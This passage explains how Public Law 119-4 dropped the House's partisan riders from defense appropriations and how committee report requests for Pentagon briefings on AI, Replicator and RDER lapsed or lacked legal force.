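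None of the House's partisan riders became law through Public Law 119-4. Its defense title contains no version of them, and the law otherwise continued the conditions in the 2024 act. McCollum said negotiators had removed the House's earlier riders from that act. The riders that lapsed included the House's ban on classifying Americans' communications as disinformation, which could have affected AI tools. The plan does cut $83,000 from the $10 billion Army National Guard personnel account under the heading "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion".

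The loss of the riders mattered less in 2025 than it would have a year earlier. Several were meant to block Biden administration memorandums and executive orders, which a new President could withdraw without an appropriations bill.

In its report, the House committee had also asked the Pentagon for briefings on AI. The deadlines for those briefings ran from the enactment of H.R. 8774, so they lapsed when the bill failed. The full-year law did not revive them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee reports did not apply to that law except where it specified, and Section 1422 mentions them only to identify which programs could receive money. The Pentagon could still brief the committees voluntarily, and the committees could ask again.

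The Senate's request for a briefing on Replicator within 60 days had the same weakness. For its review of RDER, the Senate committee instead set a fixed date, 1 October 2024, which did not depend on the bill being enacted. The date still had no legal force because it was in report language.
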